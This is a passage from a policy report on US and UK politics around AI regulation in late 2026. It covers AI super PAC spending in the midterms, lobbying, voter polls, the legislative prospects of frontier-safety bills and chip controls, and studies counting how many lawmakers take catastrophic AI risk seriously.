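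The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact or reduce it to general statements, and he had already rejected international control. The US and China signed Britain's previous attempt at an agreement, the Bletchley declaration of 2023, partly because it was not binding. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act. If ministers delay a bill until then, they could hardly introduce it before 2028, and the present Parliament must end by July 2029.

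## November and December 2026: campaign money, voters and the plans of the next Congress

Many Democrats decided in September 2026 that AI laws could wait for the next Congress, and on November 3 they won control of both chambers. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the campaign, some to support regulation and others to oppose it.

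### Two networks of super PACs

Most of that money went through super PACs, political committees that may accept donations of any size but must spend them independently of the candidates they support. The larger industry network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It funds Think Big, a committee that backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Its biggest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm also employs Martin Casado, who criticized "AI doomerism" at Schumer's 2023 forum.

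Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose it. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that criticized parts of the FRONTIER Act. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and it too has one committee for each party. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and announced a second $20 million in July. The company said the July gift could not be used to influence elections, according to NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying*. That restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use the gift for lobbying and spend more of its other money on campaigns.

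The table uses election filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and in Transformer's pages on Public First's two party committees, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The last two rows come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
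|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on federal races in the filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million by the two party committees |
| Total spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
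| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The totals are larger than those in the federal filings partly because they include spending the filings don't cover, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Accounts of how much Leading the Future raised also differ, from $80.8 million in Citation Needed's tally to $125 million in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

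The funding of the network that campaigns for transparency is harder to trace. About 94% of the money that Jobs and Democracy had raised by the end of September came from other Public First organizations, mainly Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. The filings do show individual gifts from people who work on AI, including $100,000 from Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic. Leading the Future's largest contributions are on the public record, although it also has a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret.

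Neither network was among the biggest spenders in the election. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million. The win rates in the table are not very informative, because Leading the Future gave freely to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. It lost its largest contested race of the autumn, for the Senate in South Carolina. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier. Public First's Republican candidates in close races mostly lost as well, so the national swing to the Democrats probably explains Graham's defeat better than her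 position on AI.

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah praising a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA," and one in Texas promoting a Republican as a "MAGA warrior." Voters could not have known from either ad that they were being asked to take a side on AI regulation.

### Bores and Wiener

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to elect him. He lost in June with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%, according to *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, UA.News' summary of CNBC's reporting.

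Bores lost even though more money was spent supporting him than opposing him. Attack ads may have hurt him more than friendly ones helped. The size of that support may also have hurt him by linking a candidate known for regulating AI companies to money from one of them. The winner, Micah Lasher, took advantage of that link, telling the companies on election night, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," according to Fortune (2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an expert on frontier regulation out of Congress but may not have changed how the district's member will vote.

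The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. Brockman dropped a plan to give it another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that by late October only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, and traces the retreat largely to the Bores race and public anger about data centers.

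Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, was giving up. Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The industry network does not seem to have fought him, since practically all of the $8.2 million it reported spending against Democrats in the whole election was used against Bores. Wiener's win shows that a politician can write the country's best-known frontier AI laws and still reach Congress, but it doesn't show that he could have won against an $8 million campaign.

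The two races are weak evidence that money decides elections on this issue, but a super PAC can have an effect without winning. Leading the Future copied the crypto industry's method of making an example of one opponent so that others stay quiet. If a state legislator decided last summer not to propose a frontier bill for fear of such spending, the filings would not show it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members are now more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending. Some of the network's own candidates have taken positions that support his view. Ben McAdams of Utah, whom the network spent $1.1 million to help, called for "federal guardrails" after the election, and Byron Donalds, whom it backed for governor of Florida, came out in favor of state AI regulation.

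### Lobbying

Companies also lobby Congress directly, and they must report their spending each quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, almost exactly what Leading the Future put into federal races in one election.

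The quarterly total is uncertain. Infobae pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) that the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. It blames the companies' different accounting rules, which would make the three figures hard to compare but do not explain why they add up to less than the total. POGO may have included other spending, such as amounts reported separately by outside lobbying firms.

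The older companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Much of this lobbying is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Anthropic lobbied on subjects including children's online safety, chip exports and who pays for data centers' electricity. OpenAI's subjects included safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors who share information. That protection could matter if the companies tried to slow down together, as Amodei had proposed in September, because agreements between rivals to hold back a product can violate American antitrust law.

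Public First outspent its rival on Bores and, by its own count, overall. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." A stronger complaint is that the big money on both sides comes from people with a financial stake in AI. According to Citation Needed, critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. Anthropic would have to obey those rules too, but a company of its size could afford to comply more easily than a smaller competitor, which is what Josh Hawley and others feared in 2023.

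Lobbyists who want no law also have an easier job than those who want one, because they need to stop a bill only once, in either chamber or at the White House. A sympathetic member who owes them a favor can help them do that even if most of the public disagrees.

### What voters were asked

Four polling questions from the autumn show that the public is wary of AI, but pollsters asked different groups of people about different things.

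| Poll | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Adults | 64% said AI was developing "too fast" |
| CNBC | Registered voters | 52% wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules; 32% wanted them to continue |
| CNBC | Registered voters | 63% would oppose an AI data center within 10 miles of home |
| NBC exit poll, November 3 | People who voted | 56% called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress |

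Some people who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast may have been worried about jobs, schools or elections, and their answer does not distinguish them from people who fear losing control of AI.

A more serious problem with the exit poll is that it put AI and data centers into one question, so a voter whose electricity bill had doubled and a voter who expected human extinction would have given the same answer. It also combined "crucial" with "major" and did not establish which candidates these voters preferred. In the same poll, two-thirds said that AI would harm society more than help it, but that answer does not show which harm they had in mind.

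Data centers had the more measurable effect on election day. Voters restricted or rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reports. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats used the issue to defeat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, two centers of data center construction. It quotes a Republican lobbyist, Greta Joynes, who said her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to." Speaker Mike Johnson had used that message in September as his main argument against regulating AI.

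Extinction was a smaller theme, though no longer absent. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat who had asked Altman in 2023 how a law should define dangerous models, said, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." The CNBC question about a pause comes closest to measuring support for a law on frontier models. A majority agreed with the pause, which resembles the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Respondents did not have to weigh it against a drawback such as China catching up, and support might fall if they did.

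The two concerns lead to different laws. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25, well over the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No bill on frontier safety has come to the Senate floor. A senator can vote for the permit bill, truthfully tell constituents that Congress has acted on data centers, and never take a position on loss of control. The public has become worried about AI, but politicians can satisfy much of that worry without doing what campaigners against extinction risk want.

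### The arithmetic of 2027

When the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. The House majority should be able to pass what its leaders want, but the steps after House passage are harder.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
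| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The override figures are based on every member voting. The two parties' totals add up to 100, so the 56 Democratic votes must include Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats.

Winning over four Republican senators is possible. Hawley already wants compulsory federal testing, and Ted Cruz spent September negotiating over a testing bill. But the Democrats who would need to join them do not all want the same law, and a bill moderate enough for Cruz could lose some of the 56. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." He was arguing that advocates should build a broad coalition, but the 60-vote threshold also explains why the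 group's donors can lose elections and still hope to avoid a law.

A veto would be much harder to overcome. Supporters would need a quarter of Senate Republicans and almost a fifth of House Republicans to vote against their own president. Trump has not promised to veto every AI bill. He has spoken in favor of kill switches, and the voluntary accord he reached with company heads on September 29 includes outside audits, which he called "morally binding." Congress could send him a bill making those audits compulsory and hope that he would claim it as his own. However, he prefers the industry to police itself and sees it as a support for the stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

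Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework that the White House published in March. He had in mind its goals of protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. That might produce a bill Trump would sign, but none of these goals concerns catastrophic risk. Supporters of frontier rules would have to add them and persuade the president not to object.

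A Democratic committee chair can demand documents and call company heads to testify without any Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that the party would have to "plant new forests" for its subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that the oversight plans cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Neither chamber has had an assured way to learn what the government's voluntary reviews of new models find, so an investigation could give members information they now lack even if it led to no law.

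### The FRONTIER Act without its Republican author

The most developed plan is a new version of the FRONTIER Act. The original, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of the new version, which would instead use floor preemption, allowing states to keep laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. She has not released the full text.

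If Trahan keeps the July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would replace California's weaker 15-day deadline and match New York's. If New York's new office later required developers to report near misses too, that rule could remain in force, though the original clause would have blocked it.

Laws that are stricter in one respect and looser in another will be hard to compare. California's SB 53, for example, protects some whistleblowers but allows more time for reports. A clause-by-clause comparison would keep the whistleblower protection and drop the reporting deadline, while comparing the laws as a whole would require someone to decide which is more protective overall. If the final text doesn't say which method applies, courts will decide.

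The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. These duties would let outsiders see how much of a company's research its own models do, which companies now disclose only when they choose, but would not stop the practice. Ro Khanna plans a stronger bill that would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safety controls. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, wants to ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

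Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. She doesn't need his support in the House. In the Senate the change could lose votes, because preemption gave Republicans and the industry a reason to accept the rest of the bill. Trade groups argue that a federal minimum that states can exceed would leave companies with the current patchwork of state laws plus a federal one. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell had already opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Trahan appears to think she needs to keep her own party's support first and find four Republican senators later.

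Scott Wiener will arrive in Congress with plans for transparency rules, independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them, and whistleblower protection. Much of this resembles SB 53, although that law does not require independent verification. As a first-term member, he will have more influence if a committee takes up Trahan's bill than if he introduces a rival one.

### A caucus, and a quarrel about committees

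In November a cross-party group of House members founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. More than two dozen members have joined. A caucus is an informal group that cannot vote on bills or issue subpoenas, but this one plans to help write legislation. It also wants to be a rapid-response team when an AI system malfunctions, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. In July, members learned about the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's disclosure.

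Democrats disagree about whether AI also needs a committee of its own. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs of existing committees have been lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the party's leadership, backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer won on December 1 and has not said what he thinks of the idea.

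The quarrel is partly about status, but also about whether one committee should take on AI, which is now split among several. A single committee could hire specialists and follow the subject for years. It could also make lobbying easier, since companies would know which members to cultivate, and unless the House let it send bills to the floor, it would add another set of hearings. Schumer tried to go around the committees with his 2023 forums, but ended up handing the work back to them.

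### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the people who evaluate a developer's models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

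Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce may stop a model first, and the company may challenge the final order in court afterward. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect companies from a mistaken or politically motivated order, and Anthropic had reason to want that after the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two best models in June. It would also delay action in the most urgent cases, because a judge would have to understand technical evidence about a risk that had not yet caused any harm, possibly while the model was still running.

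The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Critics could also point out that in June Amodei had called for compulsory outside tests and the power to block a model's release, as in aviation, and that Anthropic was the largest known donor to a network that promised stronger safeguards. A draft circulating among congressional staff is an opening offer, and the company may have thought this Congress would pass only a modest bill. If so, it misjudged its allies, who might have accepted a compromise from Cruz more readily than from a company that had publicly asked for more.

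### Why chip controls may pass first

Congress may still act on AI before the new members arrive. Lawmakers want to add limits on chip exports to the annual defense authorization act, a must-pass bill. The proposals include an updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries have both said they support adding chip restrictions to the final bill. In early December, lawmakers were still waiting to learn whether Trump would approve.

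A scandal gave the idea momentum. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. During those 11 days, a Republican committee chair published records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May. Members of both parties now had a specific failure to correct and an agency to blame for it.

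But chip controls had advantages over frontier safety bills even before the scandal. The Commerce Department already licenses exports, so Congress can tighten an existing system without creating a new office or deciding how safe a model must be. No state has its own export policy, so the dispute over preemption does not arise. The duties fall mainly on a few chipmakers and cloud providers, and the purpose is to hold back a rival. Members who believe the United States must win the AI race can vote for the controls, and so can members who fear superintelligence and want fewer places able to build it.

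Controls on chip sales to China would do little about the danger that witnesses have described to Congress since 2023. A ban would not require any American company to test a model, report an escape or keep the means to shut a system down. It could help indirectly, because checks on where chips are located, which Nvidia has begun to require from some overseas cloud providers, would also be useful to inspectors under an international limit on training. If controls widened the American lead, it would also be harder to argue that safety rules would hand victory to China. But Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States wanted to win the race rather than slow it, and have less reason to negotiate.

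## How many lawmakers are concerned, and what moves them: counts, surveys and experiments

A frontier safety bill will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate in 2027, so its supporters want to know how many members of Congress are worried about the worst risks from AI. Two people have used language models to count them. In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe found about 20 members who took human-level AI seriously. In November, Oz Amram found 162 members of the next Congress who took catastrophic risk seriously. Concern grew between those dates, but much of the difference comes from how they counted.

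### Two counts of Congress

For *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), Roe had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements on AI. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took human-level AI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. The scoring instructions described the politician most concerned about existential risk as one who "thinks AI is a risk to humanity—not just the US." On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not mention China or think it relevant, 50 meant it was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only one.

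Roe's script averaged the scores GPT-4o might give a member, weighted by their probability, rather than taking the most likely one. If the model assigned a 70% chance to a score of 90 and a 30% chance to a score of 30, the member received 72. This makes the scores steadier, but a member whose views were hard for the model to classify can get the same score as one who is clearly fairly concerned.

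Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roe left them out of the analysis, although they may have views they haven't stated in public. Roe put the number who took human-level AI seriously at roughly 20 and listed 21 names. Seven of the 21, including the Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin and the Republican representative Nancy Mace, were mainly or only worried about losing a race with China. The other 14 showed some concern about safety, though Roe qualified several entries with words such as "somewhat" and "maybe." These 14 are therefore a closer match than the full list to the kind of member Amram set out to count.

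Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, gave 42 senators and 120 House members an A or a B, meaning that they had made statements "taking catastrophic risk seriously." Chris Van Hollen, who had written that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today," got an A, and Chuck Schumer got a B. Because Amram treats catastrophic and existential risk as nearly the same thing, a member who fears that a chatbot will help a terrorist make a pathogen could qualify without believing that AI might escape control or that human-level AI is near.

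The two counts also cover different people. Roe studied the members who held office in January 2026, while Amram graded those who will serve from January 2027, including newly elected supporters of AI regulation. Amram also collected members' posts on X, which Roe's ordinary web searches may have missed.

Still, some of the rise must be real, because Jacob Coxon resigned between the two counts, and his resignation set off calls for action from dozens of members. Roe has published the quotes collected for every member, so someone could grade January's statements on Amram's scale. Until someone does, nobody can tell how much of the increase from 20 to 162 reflects a change in Congress.

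### How far to trust the grades

Roe checked every quote in the post and many others, and found very few errors. A sample of the scores looked reasonable but noisy. Amram had Claude grade everyone, then reviewed nearly all the senators' grades and changed a few. The House grades were checked less thoroughly, so the count of 120 House members is less reliable than the count of 42 senators.

If a tenth of those 120 grades were too generous, the House count would fall to 108. If a quarter were, it would fall to 90, or from 28% of the House to 21%. Either count would still be more than six times the 14 House members on Roe's list. The count could also be too low, if Claude overlooked a statement or graded one too harshly. Even the full 120 is 98 short of a House majority, and 42 senators are 18 short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

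A third count gives some idea of how large the errors might be. In June 2026 Anusha Mathur sorted members of Congress as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. Her article for the Washington news site NOTUS is titled *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. She found enough material to place 256 members, although her party totals add up to 255. She then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements.

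Many Democratic offices objected to being called critical, and Mathur reclassified about a dozen members, roughly one in eight of the Democrats she had first given that label. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a roundtable that AI might lead to "a revolution on our hands." After her email he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation," and she changed his label to mixed. Press officers may have been protecting their bosses' image, so the revised labels are not necessarily more accurate. But the episode suggests that an error rate of a tenth is plausible for labels of this kind, and that members may retreat from a strong statement when held to it.

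### From statements to sponsors

All three counts measure what members have said or proposed in public. One commenter on Roe's post, who had recently started working in politics, warned that a politician can express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws that can serve as an excuse.

In the progression from briefings to votes, Amram's 162 members are one step past the private meetings that campaigners such as ControlAI hold with members and staff. Far fewer have sponsored legislation. The table lists the main proposals that were before Congress or in preparation in mid-September 2026, mostly from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

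| Proposal | Members behind it | What it would mainly do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and four others | Require audits and assessors; allow emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require and use shutdown controls |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Make federal testing compulsory |
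| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (D), Mike Lawler (R) | Have federal standards experts write guidelines on finding and controlling AI agents |
| Senate testing bill, unpublished | John Thune (R), Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Have developers test models with government experts |

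That makes at most 17 names, about a tenth of the number Amram graded A or B two months later. Other members may have signed on since, and some bills had only just been announced. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Congress, because members who like a bill often wait to see whether it will advance before joining it. But the count gives a better idea than the grades of how many members were prepared to put their names to a bill.

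Only five of the 13 lead sponsors in the table (Lieu, Moran, Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders) were on Roe's January list. The other eight, including the Senate majority leader, had either kept quiet about human-level AI or discussed it in terms that did not score highly. A list of outspoken members is therefore a poor guide to who will sponsor legislation. Some people on Roe's list have also written bills that are missing from the table, including Brad Sherman, a California Democrat. His office argues in *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that AI companies study short-term harms such as loss of privacy, and that almost nobody is working on "truly catastrophic risks."

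Neither chamber has voted on any of these measures. The closest thing to a recorded position is the Senate's 2025 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, which had little to do with frontier risk. Even Hawley, whom Roe counted among the concerned, told Roll Call that the people endangered were "individuals and workers" (*AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, 2025).

The signatures on ControlAI's campaign statement and on the September 2026 letter asking for a ban on superintelligence are the best evidence of how many British lawmakers are concerned. They are easier to interpret than Amram's grades because everyone who signed agreed to the same words, but they leave out lawmakers who are worried but dislike the wording.

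### Party and technical training

Roe compared members' scores with a measure of how liberal or conservative they are and found no clear partisan split over human-level AI. The 21 members named are ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. The parties differ more in what worries them. Nine of the 14 members who showed concern about safety were Democrats and four were Republicans, while six of the seven who worried mainly about China were Republicans.

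Roe also thought that moderates might be less concerned than members at either extreme, but admitted that the sample was small. A commenter pointed out that this pattern could be an illusion, because Congress has few moderates and few members who worry about extinction. A chart would show hardly any members in both groups, whether or not moderates are less concerned.

The partisan split is much wider on AI in general. Mathur classed nearly 70% of Republicans as positive and nearly 60% of Democrats as critical, with less than 15% of each party on the opposite side. But her categories mix many subjects. A Democrat could be classed as critical over electricity bills, and Republicans who wanted faster permits for data centers counted as positive, whatever they thought about loss of control. That probably explains why the parties are so divided on AI as a whole even though almost equal numbers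 of Republicans and Democrats sponsor the frontier bills.

The parties' positions are also recent. In *Making AI policy*, a podcast from the Niskanen Center think tank in Washington, Grossmann said that researchers who studied earlier congressional bills found Democrats more active and more positive than Republicans in promoting AI. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the early cooperation "ground to a halt" after President Trump chose a hands-off approach.

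Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), looked for the causes of polarization in state legislatures. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early on, AI did not yet fit a fixed political category, so a sponsor could avoid a party fight by presenting a bill as, say, a technical matter of insurance pricing, a tactic they call "subsystem shopping." Cooperation became harder when AI was linked to subjects the parties already disagreed on, when lobbyists organized, and when bills went beyond creating study groups to imposing obligations.

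Frontier safety may be following the same path. Voluntary testing had support from both parties in 2024, but legislators now have to decide on licenses, shutdown orders and state powers, which raise old arguments about the size of government. Sponsors who describe catastrophic risk as a national security issue are using the framing Republicans are most comfortable with. The survey is limited by its size. Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 legislators and fewer than 2% took part, and those who answered an unsolicited email about AI were probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

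Roe noticed that three of the members most concerned about safety have some technical background. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s. Lieu has a computer science degree and has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally." Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. In her briefings for ControlAI, García Martínez also found that a background in computer science mattered more than party.

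This is suggestive at best. Roe started with concerned members and noticed their training, but the right test would start with all the technically trained members and count how many are concerned. Obernolte, for instance, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and is not on Roe's list, though he later wrote the most detailed frontier bill in Congress. All three of Roe's examples are Democrats, so party could explain part of the pattern. Training may also affect members' confidence to talk about their worry in public more than it creates the worry.

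### Stories or expert information

The best experiment on legislators and AI suggests that the choice between facts and stories matters less than campaigners think. They disagree about whether to lead with experts, test results or a vivid story when they meet lawmakers.

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, an experiment they describe in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Each office received one of six messages at random. The messages told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only described the think tank as a baseline for comparison. Each type had one version that stressed technological competition and one that stressed ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

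The Schiffs then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Compared with the plain message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices responded to the plain message, about 13 would have responded to either of the others.

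Schiff and Schiff (2024) report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that messages about ethics did as well as messages about competition in both parties. Offices in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more responsive, as were those in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Campaigners therefore get the most attention from well-staffed legislatures, although members elsewhere may need the information more.

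Clicking takes little effort, and often an aide does it. The experiment does not show that anyone changed their mind or voted differently. It also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and none of the messages warned of extinction. Nobody seems to have run a randomized test of whether an extinction warning makes legislators more or less willing to meet, which is what ControlAI and its critics disagree about. A campaign with a list of several hundred offices could easily do so by randomly varying the first line of its emails.

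The results do fit one feature of the reaction to Coxon. An insider's resignation is both a personal story and expert testimony, so members did not have to prefer one to the other. The Schiffs' experiment did not test whether combining the two has a larger effect than either alone, because no office received both.

### What officials and MPs told pollsters

Surveys can reach politicians who have never made a statement about AI, and they let respondents answer anonymously. No published survey of a representative sample of Congress or Parliament has yet included a question about extinction.

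The largest survey of American officeholders covered local government. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, analyzed answers from 1,028 elected officials in counties, cities and townships, about half surveyed in spring 2022 and the rest a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Of these officials, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected it to increase misinformation, and 56% expected it to make a war between great powers more likely. The questionnaire listed 17 effects of AI, but extinction and loss of control were not among them.

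Sixty-four percent agreed that the government should regulate AI, and 72% supported rules to ensure that deployed systems are safe, robust and fair. But 54% did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed much more about what to do, as in Congress.

Support for regulation rose between the two waves, most sharply among Republicans, a majority of whom favored it by 2023. Officials' expectations about AI's effects did not change detectably. This suggests that an event like ChatGPT's release can make politicians more willing to act without making them more pessimistic, perhaps because they now see the subject as part of their job. However, Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each year, and much else happened between the waves, so they cannot attribute the change to ChatGPT. Local officials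 are also an imperfect guide to the views of members of Congress, who have specialist staff and hear from lobbyists every week.

In Britain, YouGov surveyed 108 MPs between May 3 and May 31, 2023, for a network of AI policy professionals called Appraise. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. According to Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, 45% thought AI was developing too fast, and 60% would put safety first, against 14% who would put innovation first. Just 6% believed that existing regulators had the skills to govern AI, with almost no difference between Labour and the Conservatives. MPs distrusted some uses more than others. Two-thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 9% expected AI's effects to be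 fairly distributed, Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*

With a sample of 108 out of 650 MPs, a figure such as 44% could be off by about nine percentage points. The 6% represents six or seven people, so the comparison between parties depends on very few MPs. The survey ended the day after the extinction statement appeared, and about half of the MPs now in the Commons were first elected in 2024. It is useful mainly as a baseline, showing that many MPs already doubted the government's policy of relying on existing regulators.

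### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

A common objection to the campaign is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and fraud. Appraise's co-founder raised it when the MP survey came out, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). The Lords communications committee made the same argument in 2024.

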